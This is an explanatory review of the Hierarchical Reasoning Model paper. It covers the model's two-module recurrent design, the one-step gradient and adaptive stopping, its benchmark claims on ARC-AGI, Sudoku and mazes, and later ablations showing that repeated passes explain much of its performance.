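# The Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper: its architecture, its claims and the tests of them

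## What the paper claimed and how it compared itself with language models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network that solves grid puzzles: Sudokus, mazes and the coloured patterns of ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presented the network. Guan Wang, founder and chief executive of the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, wrote the paper with eight co-authors from Sapient and Tsinghua University, including Sen Song and Yasin Abbasi Yadkori. They reported that a network of 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples per benchmark, outscored well-known language models, one of them about 25,000 times larger.

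The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 26 June 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an August 2025 analysis by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives the date as 8 June. That date cannot be right for the posted version, because it cites web pages that its authors consulted on 16 and 22 June. Sapient Intelligence (2025) announced the open-source release of the code on 21 July.

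### Some terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the numbers in that arithmetic that training gradually adjusts to bring the outputs close to the right answers. The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly on its own output, so it can compute for longer without more parameters.

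Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Wang and colleagues did not pretrain HRM and instead trained it from random parameters on puzzles alone.

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Each piece of text, or token, that the model writes becomes input for the next one. By mid-2025 every frontier laboratory used some form of chain of thought, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. HRM instead uses one slow and one fast recurrent module to revise a set of internal numbers repeatedly, without writing out its reasoning. This is called latent reasoning.

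### The argument for reasoning without words

"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" begins its argument with the fixed depth of Transformers. A Transformer with eight layers performs eight rounds of processing, however hard the puzzle is. Some problems are difficult to solve in a fixed number of rounds. In a hard Sudoku, the solver may have to suppose a digit, follow the consequences from cell to cell, reach a contradiction and back up, and each step depends on the one before.

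This intuition has a formal version in complexity theory. Wang and colleagues cite proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and by David Chiang, that fixed-depth Transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a constant number of layers, however large the input. Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ to exclude many problems that an ordinary program solves quickly.

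Experiments also support this. Lucas Lehnert and colleagues trained a 175-million-parameter Transformer on a million examples, and its accuracy on 30×30 mazes stayed below 20% even with 64 tries per maze. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer on the full version of their Sudoku data, more than 3.8 million puzzles, and it solved 16.9% of the test set.

Language models get around the limit by writing out their reasoning, because every token triggers another pass through all the layers and a long chain of thought therefore allows a long computation. Wang and colleagues accept this and describe chain of thought as a way for fixed-depth models to compensate. Wang was blunter in Sapient's press release, calling it "only a workaround". They object that the model must break the problem into the right verbal steps, that it needs a great deal of training data, and that long answers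 are slow. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the paper that later simplified HRM, also notes that a single incorrect token can invalidate an answer. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, and Wang and colleagues cite neuroscientists who hold that language serves mainly for communication. They model their two modules on the cortex, which has slower and faster circuits.

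This is a good argument against answering in one pass, but a weaker one against chain of thought. In a 2024 paper that Wang and colleagues cite, Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a slightly modified Transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, provided it may write enough intermediate steps. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a 2025 review from MIT, Ge, Liao and Poggio likewise doubt that Transformers' trouble with logic is a fundamental limitation. They suggest that researchers may have explored recurrent and latent uses of Transformers too little. HRM is consistent with this, since both of its modules consist of Transformer blocks.

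Latent reasoning is also harder to check. A person can read the steps in a chain of thought, however reliable they are. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study of HRM's internal mechanism, points out that latent reasoning removes this audit trail, the most accessible one.

Wang and colleagues make a further theoretical claim, that HRM is computationally universal: with enough memory and time, it could carry out any computation that any computer can. The condition matters a great deal. HRM as tested made at most 16 full passes over a puzzle, and Jolicoeur-Martineau works out the resulting depth:

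4 layers × (2 + 1) module updates × 2 cycles × 16 passes = 384 layers

That is far deeper than eight, but it is still a limit. The authors also say that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that loops over its own layers, has the same theoretical property, so universality does not set HRM apart. The novelty they claim is practical. They believe HRM overcomes two problems with earlier recurrent networks, which tended to settle on an answer too soon and took a lot of memory to train.

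### The puzzles

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task typically contains two to five demonstration pairs, in which an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids can be as large as 30×30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts and succeeds if either one reproduces the whole output grid. Two people who tried the benchmark's private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

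ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which often interact or must be applied in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public. They also warn that scores below 5% on this version are generally not meaningful, because lucky pattern-matching can produce them.

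Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme because they found the usual collections too easy. They measured difficulty by how often a fast solver program has to guess and then backtrack. Their puzzles average 22 backtracks, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent handmade set. An answer counts only if it matches the puzzle's unique solution exactly.

In Maze-Hard, a model must find the shortest route through a 30×30 maze. The authors kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. A valid but longer route scores nothing. There are 1,000 mazes for training and another 1,000 for testing.

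### The scores

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (27 million parameters) | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Direct prediction (27 million) | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 34.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7, 8K (Anthropic) | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | 15.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

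"Direct prediction" is an ordinary eight-layer Transformer of HRM's size that the authors trained the same way. "8K" is Claude's reasoning budget, about 8,000 tokens. The numbers come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's tables, except for Claude's two ARC-AGI figures. Those come from Chollet and colleagues, because Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a version of Claude with twice that budget.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* claims "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudokus and large mazes in its abstract, and Sapient Intelligence repeated the phrase to the press. HRM's results were remarkable for a model trained on only 1,000 examples, but they were not close to perfect, since it failed on 45% of the Sudokus and about a quarter of the mazes.

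### How fair the comparison was

The language models' scores of zero are weak evidence against chain of thought. Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 Sudokus before testing it on Sudokus, and on 1,000 mazes before testing it on mazes. They gave the language models no such training and sent them the puzzles through an API, the interface that lets one program query another. Testing whether written reasoning fails on these puzzles would require training a language model on the same examples, and the paper reports no such experiment.

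On ARC-AGI the differences are subtler. HRM's training data included the demonstration pairs from the test tasks, though not the test answers, whereas a language model is given those pairs only in its prompt. HRM also solved 1,000 altered copies of each test puzzle (shifted, rotated, flipped or recoloured) and submitted the two most common answers. Some language models had prior exposure to the benchmark too. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview, an early version of its o3 model, on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 was not directly trained on the benchmark but likely had some indirect exposure to it.

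The test sets differed too. HRM's 40.3% comes from the 400 public evaluation tasks, while the leaderboard scores beside it come from a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps offline. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets of ARC-AGI-1 are not equally hard. HRM scored 32% when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private tasks, which moved it slightly below o3-mini-high.

Although HRM is a small network, that run cost $1.48 per task, largely because the model has to train and solve in a single job. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed costs of $0.50 per task for o3 at its high setting and $0.06 for the original DeepSeek R1.

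Direct prediction is a much better baseline than the language models, since it shares HRM's data, training setup and size. HRM scores 1.9 times as high as direct prediction on ARC-AGI-1, which the paper rounds up to "more than a twofold" improvement. On Sudoku and mazes, direct prediction fails completely, while HRM solves most of the puzzles. Something in HRM clearly helps, but the comparison can't show what, because the two models differ in several ways at once.

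### Higher scores in 2025 and since

Wang and colleagues took their language-model scores for ARC-AGI from the official leaderboard, citing Chollet and colleagues. The table in that paper, dated 14 May 2025, has three entries above HRM's 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1: the ARChitects, winners of the 2024 ARC Prize competition, with 56.0%; o3 (medium), with 53.0%; and o4-mini (medium), with 41.8%. The HRM comparison omits all three. On ARC-AGI-2, no entry in the table exceeds 3.0%, so HRM's 5.0% appeared to lead.

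Any lead the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had over language models on ARC-AGI-2 was brief. ARC Prize's comparison, first posted on 5 June 2025 and apparently updated soon afterwards, lists four language models that scored above 5.0% on the benchmark's semi-private tasks, the highest being Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%.

OpenAI's o3-preview was tested on the same public ARC-AGI-1 tasks as HRM. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 82.8%, and 91.5% when OpenAI allowed it 172 times as much computation. Both results are at least twice HRM's score and came six months earlier. Both runs were also very expensive. ARC Prize later priced the cheaper one at $167 per task.

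HRM beat the three language models in the paper's comparison, under the paper's own test conditions, but it scored well below the best systems of the day on ARC-AGI-1. It was notable for doing as well as it did with only 27 million parameters and no pretraining. ARC Prize, which criticized much else in the paper, called HRM's semi-private result impressive for such a small model.

Language models have since come close to exhausting both versions of the benchmark:

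| System | Listed by ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | June 2025 | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (16K) | June 2025 | 35.7% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

However, not every recent model scores higher than HRM. In October 2026, ARC Prize listed NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

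## How the model computes, learns and decides when to stop

### One Sudoku, from grid to answer

HRM and the direct-prediction Transformer both receive a Sudoku as 81 symbols in reading order, each a digit or a marker for a blank cell. HRM's input network replaces each symbol with a list of 512 numbers, called its embedding. Here x stands for the whole embedded grid.

Direct prediction passes x through eight layers once and reads off an answer. HRM also keeps two internal states, each with 512 numbers per cell. The fast, low-level module (L) has the state z_L, and the slow, high-level module (H) has z_H. Their starting values are random and stay the same throughout training.

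Each module consists of four Transformer layers, in which the numbers for one cell can draw on those for every other cell. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* gives the two update rules, which in simplified notation are:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

Here f_L and f_H are the modules, the plus signs add the states number by number, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old state. In each cycle, L runs several times while z_H stays fixed, and then H runs once. After the last cycle, an output network turns each cell's part of z_H into a probability for every digit, and the most likely digit becomes the answer for that cell. The whole pass from x to a completed grid is called a segment.

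H receives the puzzle only through z_L. Ren and Liu (2026) point out in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM maps one sequence to another and can overwrite the digits given as clues.

The output network reads only z_H, so z_H must hold the answer by the end of a segment. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* tested this directly on Sudoku by replacing one puzzle's z_H with another's. The output shifted towards the second puzzle and partly rewrote the first puzzle's clues. In mazes, however, the partial route was mainly in z_L, so the two modules' roles vary by task.

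### Hierarchical convergence

A recurrent network tends to approach a fixed point, a state that further updates don't change, after which extra steps are no longer useful. Wang and colleagues designed the two modules to delay this through what they call hierarchical convergence. L settles towards a fixed point that depends on z_H, and each H update then moves that point.

Suppose, for example, that z_L and z_H were single numbers and L's rule were to halve z_L and add z_H. With z_H at 1 and z_L starting from 0, z_L goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, in ever smaller steps towards 2. If H then changes z_H to 3, the target becomes 6 and L makes large changes again, with the next update taking z_L from 1.75 to 3.875.

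The paper supports this with a plot of residuals, which measure how much a state changes from one step to the next. In an ordinary recurrent network, the residuals soon fall close to zero. In HRM, L's residuals fall within each cycle and jump after each H update, while H's residuals decline more slowly.

That plot shows a model with seven cycles of seven L steps. The published experiments used two cycles of two L steps, so L has only two steps to settle before its target changes. The modules run in the order L, L, H, L, L, H. These six calls of four layers each make 24 layers per segment, or 384 layers over the full 16 segments.

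More depth inside a segment helps only up to a point. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained HRM on Sudoku-Extreme at different depths, accuracy rose from 46.4% with nine layers per segment to 55.0% with 24 and 61.6% with 48, then fell to 57.5% with 168.

### Why training needs a shortcut

Training depends on the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the error. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs the values that layer produced when the network computed its output. In a recurrent network, each step counts as another set of layers. Backpropagation through time, the standard method for such networks, must therefore store the values from every step, so doubling the number of steps doubles the memory needed.

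Computing time grows too. HRM scores its answer after every segment. If the gradient from each of 16 scores went back to the start, the backward computation would cover 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 segments in total. Ren and Liu describe this growth as quadratic.

HRM is trained with a one-step gradient, which differentiates only the last L update and the last H update and treats all earlier states as constants. The gradient passes through eight of a segment's 24 layers, no more than in the direct-prediction Transformer, and the memory it needs does not grow with the number of steps.

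### The derivation

Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with mathematics from deep equilibrium models, a family of networks that Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019. Let F be the function that carries z_H from one cycle to the next, and let θ be the parameters. Suppose that z_H has reached a fixed point z\*:

z\* = F(z\*, θ)

A small change in θ moves z\* in two ways. It changes F itself, and it changes the state that goes into F. Differentiating both sides gives one term for each:

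dz\*/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + J · dz\*/dθ

J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how strongly each number in F's output responds to each number in the incoming state. Collecting the dz\*/dθ terms gives:

dz\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

Here, I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The implicit function theorem guarantees this result if F is continuously differentiable and I − J has an inverse. The formula does not depend on the states that led to z\*, so training does not have to store them.

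Inverting such a large matrix is expensive. When repeated multiplication by J shrinks towards zero, the inverse equals an infinite sum, the Neumann series:

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The first term covers the direct effect of θ on the latest update. The later terms cover its effects through one earlier update, two earlier updates and so on. The one-step gradient keeps only I, which leaves:

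dz\*/dθ ≈ ∂F/∂θ

The authors make this approximation for both H and L, assuming that L's state has reached its own fixed point within the cycle. The gradient then runs from the output network through the last H update and the last L update to the input embedding.

### A case with one number

For the update z ← 0.5z + θ, the fixed point satisfies z = 0.5z + θ, so z = 2θ and the true gradient with respect to θ is 2. J is 0.5, and the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … also sums to 2. The shortcut keeps only the first term, so it gives a gradient of 1.

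In a real network, this error varies, so the shortcut can change the gradient's direction as well as its size. Where J is 0.9, the true factor is 10, and where J is −0.5, it is two thirds, but the shortcut uses 1 in both cases. If the error halved every part of the gradient, larger training steps would make up for it.

With θ = 1 and a start at zero, the model in the example reaches 1 after one update and 1.5 after two. If it stops there, it has not reached the fixed point at 2. The exact gradient of this two-step computation is also 1.5, which differs from both the theorem's value and the shortcut's.

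### The objection that there is no fixed point

Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM is unlikely to have reached a fixed point when it applies the implicit function theorem. Deep equilibrium models use a solver to search for one. HRM makes four module calls (L, L, H, L), then takes the gradient through two more (L, H). When those last two begin, L has run only once since H's first update.

The paper's residual plot supports the objection, even though it shows the much longer seven-by-seven setting. H's residual stays well above zero at every step. L's residual gets closer to zero only after many cycles, and it is still far from zero after the first L step of a cycle, which is where HRM would apply the theorem.

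Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that training on Sudoku-Extreme averages fewer than two segments per puzzle. Most of the learning therefore happens early, where the assumption that the state has settled is weakest. Each segment starts from the state the last one left, so the state may have settled by the 16th segment, when the model has made 94 calls before the gradient begins. However, Ren and Liu later found that even a trained HRM sometimes moves away from a correct answer.

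The one-step gradient can still work without the theorem. It is the exact gradient for the narrower problem of changing the parameters so that one more L update and one more H update from the present state produce a better answer. *RTSM* (2026), a paper on recursive models for time series, compares it to truncated backpropagation through time, in which training follows the gradient back for only a limited number of steps. Used as a heuristic of this kind, it saves the same memory and needs no fixed point, but it is no longer guaranteed to approximate the gradient of the whole computation. It also gives early updates no credit for making a later one possible.

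Experiments on related models suggest that convergence is optional. Jolicoeur-Martineau put a true fixed-point solver into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified HRM with one small network, and found that it trained more slowly and generalised worse. But *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for a 27-million-parameter model trained explicitly to reach fixed points. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) reports 93.7% for a five-million-parameter model with extra training terms that push it towards a stable state. Both models also differ from HRM in other ways, so their scores cannot be attributed to convergence alone.

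A longer gradient isn't always better, either. TRM improved greatly when Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the one-step gradient with a longer one, but Jani (2026), in *When Better Gradients Hurt*, found no benefit for a smaller HRM trained on 500 Sudokus and 500 altered copies. It solved 9.2% of the test puzzles with the one-step gradient and 8.7% with full backpropagation. Jani concludes that full backpropagation harms the two-module design, but a difference of half a percentage point at such low accuracy is weak evidence for that.

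*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more controlled test on arithmetic that varied only how far the gradient reached. Accuracy did not rise steadily as the gradient reached further. Two settings that backpropagated through the same number of updates, but in different places, gave very different results on problems unlike the training data.

Sapient has since moved away from the original shortcut. In *HRM-Text* (2026), its language-model successor to HRM, the gradient covers the last two module calls early in training and gradually extends to the last five. *Mimir* (2026), which describes another language model with the same design, reports extending the gradient to all eight calls. To keep training stable, its developers had to reduce each module's learning rate in proportion to the number of its calls that the gradient covered.

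### Deep supervision

The one-step gradient works within a segment. Deep supervision links the segments together. For each puzzle, training repeats this loop:

1. Run one segment from the saved state and produce a complete answer.
2. Compare the answer with the solution, cell by cell.
3. Compute the one-step gradient and adjust the parameters.
4. Save the new state as plain numbers, with no record of how they arose, and use it to start the next segment.

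Because of the fourth step, no gradient passes back to an earlier segment. A puzzle that runs for 16 segments produces 16 parameter updates, so each segment after the first starts from a state computed by a slightly older version of the network. Wang and colleagues say this gives H more frequent feedback and makes training more stable.

Training scores every segment against the full solution, so a partial result gets credit only for the cells it already has right, not for how useful it is to the next segment. Ge and colleagues therefore compare HRM to a diffusion model, which generates images by repeatedly removing noise. They consider it closest to consistency models, a variant that learns to jump from any noisy state straight to the finished image. In HRM, unfinished states take the place of the noisy images.

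The comparison also weakens a biological argument for HRM. Wang and colleagues consider their training method more brain-like because it does not replay a long history of states. Ge and colleagues answer that diffusion models have the same advantage, and that HRM must still send errors backwards through the layers of its Transformer blocks. It is an open question whether a brain could do that.

### Adaptive computation time

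Adaptive computation time (ACT) is a learned rule for stopping before 16 segments, which avoids wasting computation on training puzzles the model has already solved. After each segment, a small extra output layer takes z_H as input and produces two values between 0 and 1. Q_halt estimates the reward for stopping now, and Q_continue the reward for going on.

The model learns these values by Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the eventual reward of each possible action. Stopping earns 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing in itself but allows the model to stop later. The targets after segment m are:

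G_halt = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

G_continue = the larger of Q_halt and Q_continue after segment m + 1

At the maximum number of segments, G_continue is simply the next Q_halt. Suppose that the model's answer after segment 3 is wrong, and that after segment 4 it estimates Q_halt at 0.9 and Q_continue at 0.7. The targets for segment 3 are then 0 for halting and 0.9 for continuing. Training adds the errors in both estimates to the error in the answer:

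loss = answer loss + binary cross-entropy(Q, G)

Binary cross-entropy is a standard penalty that grows steeply when an estimate is confident and wrong.

The model stops when Q_halt exceeds Q_continue or when it reaches the maximum number of segments. Training sometimes sets a random minimum of two or more segments so that the model explores longer runs. When the model stops on a puzzle, a new one replaces it.

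Wang and colleagues write that minimising this loss leads to "nearly optimal stopping decisions". That is true only in a limited sense, because the rewards include no penalty for taking longer. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model stops after one segment or 16. If the answer is already right and would stay right, the values of stopping and continuing should be equal, so small errors in the estimates determine whether the model stops.

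### How much computation ACT saves

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* compares ACT with a fixed number of segments on Sudoku-Extreme-Full. As the maximum number of segments rose, the average number used under ACT stayed low and stable, and accuracy remained close to that of the fixed-length models. ARC Prize likewise found on ARC-AGI-1 that a model with ACT used fewer segments in training and scored within a few percentage points of one with a fixed 16 segments.

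Ge and colleagues found that the released code loses those savings at evaluation, because it ignores the learned stopping rule and almost always runs the maximum number of segments. They changed the code to let the model stop by itself and tried two rules, one using Q_halt alone and the other using the difference between the two values, with a range of thresholds. Some hard Sudokus needed only a few segments, but running the maximum number gave the best accuracy overall.

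ACT also doubles the number of forward passes for each parameter update in training, which the paper does not mention. Jolicoeur-Martineau found this in the official code. The target for continuing depends on the Q values of the next segment, so the code runs a whole extra segment, with all six module calls, just to obtain them.

Even so, ACT reduces the work per puzzle. At two segments per puzzle, training needs four forward passes and two backward passes, while a fixed schedule of 16 segments needs 16 of each. Jolicoeur-Martineau kept early stopping in TRM but removed the value for continuing, training the model only to predict whether its current answer was correct. This eliminated the extra forward pass, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 87.4%, compared with 86.1% with HRM's version of ACT. The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead stops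 when its state has converged.

### Extra segments at test time

Wang and colleagues also report that HRM can use more segments at test time than it had in training. On Sudoku-Extreme-Full, a model trained with a maximum of eight segments became more accurate when they allowed it 16. The gains on ARC-AGI were minimal, which they attribute to its tasks needing only a few transformations to solve.

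An independent retraining on the full Sudoku data supports the first result. *HRM Checkpoint*, the model's documentation page, describes a network with eight L steps per cycle and a training maximum of eight segments. These are its results on 422,786 test puzzles:

| Segments allowed | Puzzles solved | Puzzles left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.97% | 160,780 |
| 8 | 97.30% | 11,399 |
| 16 | 98.71% | 5,460 |
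| 128 | 99.84% | 675 |
| 1,024 | 99.96% | 167 |

The developer removed each puzzle from the test once the model had solved it, so the figures do not account for correct answers that the model would later have changed to wrong ones. This is reasonable for Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, but there is no such simple check for an ARC-AGI answer.

The paper's phrase "nearly perfect" accurately describes Sudoku models like these, which were trained on the full data, but not the model trained on 1,000 puzzles.

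## Whether two levels or repeated passes explain the results

HRM adds two things to an ordinary Transformer: the fast and slow modules inside each segment, and the outer loop that carries their states from one segment to the next. Wang and colleagues attribute HRM's results mainly to the two modules. Later experiments mostly suggest that the outer loop contributes more, although in one set of them keeping two separate states helped.

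### The comparison with direct prediction

The paper's main evidence for hierarchy is that HRM scored nearly twice as high as direct prediction on ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to HRM's "hierarchical framework" and to ACT. Because ACT is a rule for when to stop running segments, the baseline it improved on almost certainly answered in a single pass. In later tests by ARC Prize, as summarised by Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM scored 19% when trained with only one segment, close to the 21.0% for direct prediction.

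The comparison therefore changed both the architecture and the number of passes. Separating their effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a model while keeping the rest. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the paper has no ablation table. It does have a plot for the full Sudoku data, in which HRM keeps improving with depth while standard architectures level off. Those architectures apparently include a recurrent Transformer, which would make the plot better evidence for two levels. But the paper shows no such baseline for ARC-AGI or for the small training sets.

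### The comparison with mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of hierarchy inside the trained network. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of states varies in. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the states, whose eigenvalues λ give the amount of variance along each direction:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10. If it is split between two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variance lies along one of them.

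In the mouse cortex, the participation ratio tends to rise from sensory areas to the areas that combine information from many sources. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between H and L when a model trained on the full Sudoku data solved 100 puzzles:

| | L | H | H divided by L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained HRM | 30.22 | 89.95 | 2.98 |
| Untrained HRM | 42.09 | 40.75 | 0.97 |
| Mouse cortex | | | about 2.25 |

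The comparison with an untrained network shows that the gap comes from training, not from the architecture, but it doesn't show that the gap helps HRM solve problems. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper calls this evidence "correlational" and leaves the causal question to future work. It considers restricting H's dimensionality to see whether performance suffers, but warns that this could disturb training in other ways.

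A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that H must end up holding a different finished grid for every puzzle, while L does not have to. This would also explain why H's ratio grew as the number of puzzles increased from 10 to 100 and L's did not. All 100 puzzles were Sudokus, so the measurement provides little evidence about the flexibility across tasks that neuroscientists associate with higher cortical areas. The match with the mouse is also loose, since the model's 2.98 is about a third higher than the mouse's 2.25.

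### Repeated passes on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize published the first detailed ablations on 15 August 2025, led by Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea. The team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of about 27 million parameters and left everything else unchanged, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the scores as 35.7% for the Transformer and 39.0% for HRM.

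Changing the outer loop had a much larger effect. When ARC Prize raised the maximum number of segments in training from one to two, HRM's score rose by 13 points. With eight segments, the score was twice as high as with one.

Some results do favour HRM. The two models scored the same with one segment, but HRM led whenever there were more, though its lead shrank as the number grew. ARC Prize cautions that HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference. HRM runs 24 layers per segment, while a Transformer of the same size runs eight. Computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, however, because HRM did worse when the team increased the number of H or L steps beyond two. The two modules may therefore add a few points themselves.

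ARC Prize then separated the outer loop's effect on training from its effect at test time. A model trained with up to 16 segments but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Running more segments at test time made less difference. Much of the loop's benefit therefore comes from training. This fits Ge and colleagues' comparison with consistency models, since training on many unfinished states could also improve the answer after the first segment.

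Ge and colleagues also ask whether HRM is truly recurrent or just works like a very deep ordinary network. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide relevant evidence in *Universal Reasoning Model*, which compares Transformers that used the same amount of computation on ARC-AGI-1, scoring only each model's first answer. One that ran the same four layers eight times scored 40.0%, while one with 32 separate layers scored 23.75%, despite having eight times as many parameters. Reusing layers thus seems to help beyond the depth it adds. Another model, which had 16 wider layers and ran each only once, scored zero, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to train large networks on so little data.

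The looped Transformer in that test had no separate H and L modules. In the same group's runs, HRM scored 34.4% and TRM, a simplified version of HRM, scored 40.0%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gains on ARC-AGI come mainly from recurrence and the Transformer's nonlinear components, not from elaborate architecture.

### Sudoku without the slow module

Results on ARC-AGI might not carry over to Sudoku, where Wang and colleagues found that extra computation helps more. Ge and colleagues removed H and doubled L to eight layers, which leaves an ordinary eight-layer Transformer inside the outer loop. They report that it performed "similarly or slightly better" than HRM and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM. Their evidence is a training curve, apparently for Sudoku, and they give no final score in the text.

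*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, by Leo Rodrigues and Jian Kang, gives actual scores. They trained four other models on the same 1,000 Sudokus and their altered copies, then tested them on 500 new puzzles:

| Model | Repeated passes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | up to 16 | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer | up to 16 | 48.4% |
| Plain Transformer | 1 | 0.4% |
| GRU (an older recurrent design) | 1 | 0.0% |

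The GRU is recurrent only in that it reads the grid one cell after another, and it does not go back to revise its answer. The Recurrent Transformer has a single state and runs eight layers per pass, or 128 over 16 passes, compared with HRM's 384. The Recurrent Transformer slightly outscored the public HRM model on these puzzles.

The comparison does not establish that one state is better than two, because the difference is slight and chance alone can move a score on 500 puzzles by about four points either way. Rodrigues and Kang also used the same 500 puzzles to pick each baseline's best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The Recurrent Transformer scored 34.4% at one checkpoint, 51.4% at a later one and 25.4% at the last. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between models that revise their answers and models that don't.

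### One small network with two states

Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM takes the simplification further and improves the results. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards. TRM keeps two states but gives them plainer names: y is the current answer, in place of z_H, and z is the working memory, in place of z_L. A single two-layer network updates both:

z ← net(x + y + z), six times

y ← net(y + z), once

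The input includes the puzzle x only when the network updates z, so it indicates which job the network is doing. A segment consists of three such rounds, or 42 layers. The gradient passes through every update in the last round, whereas HRM's gradient passes through only two updates.

With about seven million parameters, TRM scored 74.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. All four scores are higher than HRM's. A version for Sudoku replaced attention, the part of a Transformer that lets cells use information from one another, with a fixed pattern of connections. It scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme but solved none of the mazes.

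Jolicoeur-Martineau used the Sudoku version for the ablations:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| One network, two states, full gradient | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |

Using separate networks for the two states doubled the number of parameters and lowered accuracy by five points, probably because a larger network overfits 1,000 puzzles more easily. Jolicoeur-Martineau also found lower accuracy with more layers. A four-layer network with fewer steps scored 79.5%.

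Separate states, however, helped a great deal. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that a model needs both its current answer, so that it has something definite to improve, and its working, which records how it reached that answer. A model with only one state has to store both in the same place. Splitting the working memory further brought no benefit.

TRM also keeps part of HRM's hierarchy, because it updates one state six times for every update of the other. The single-state version removes both the second state and this difference in update rates, so either change could explain the 15.5-point drop. TRM is good evidence against the need for two specialised modules, but it does not rule out a benefit from two timescales.

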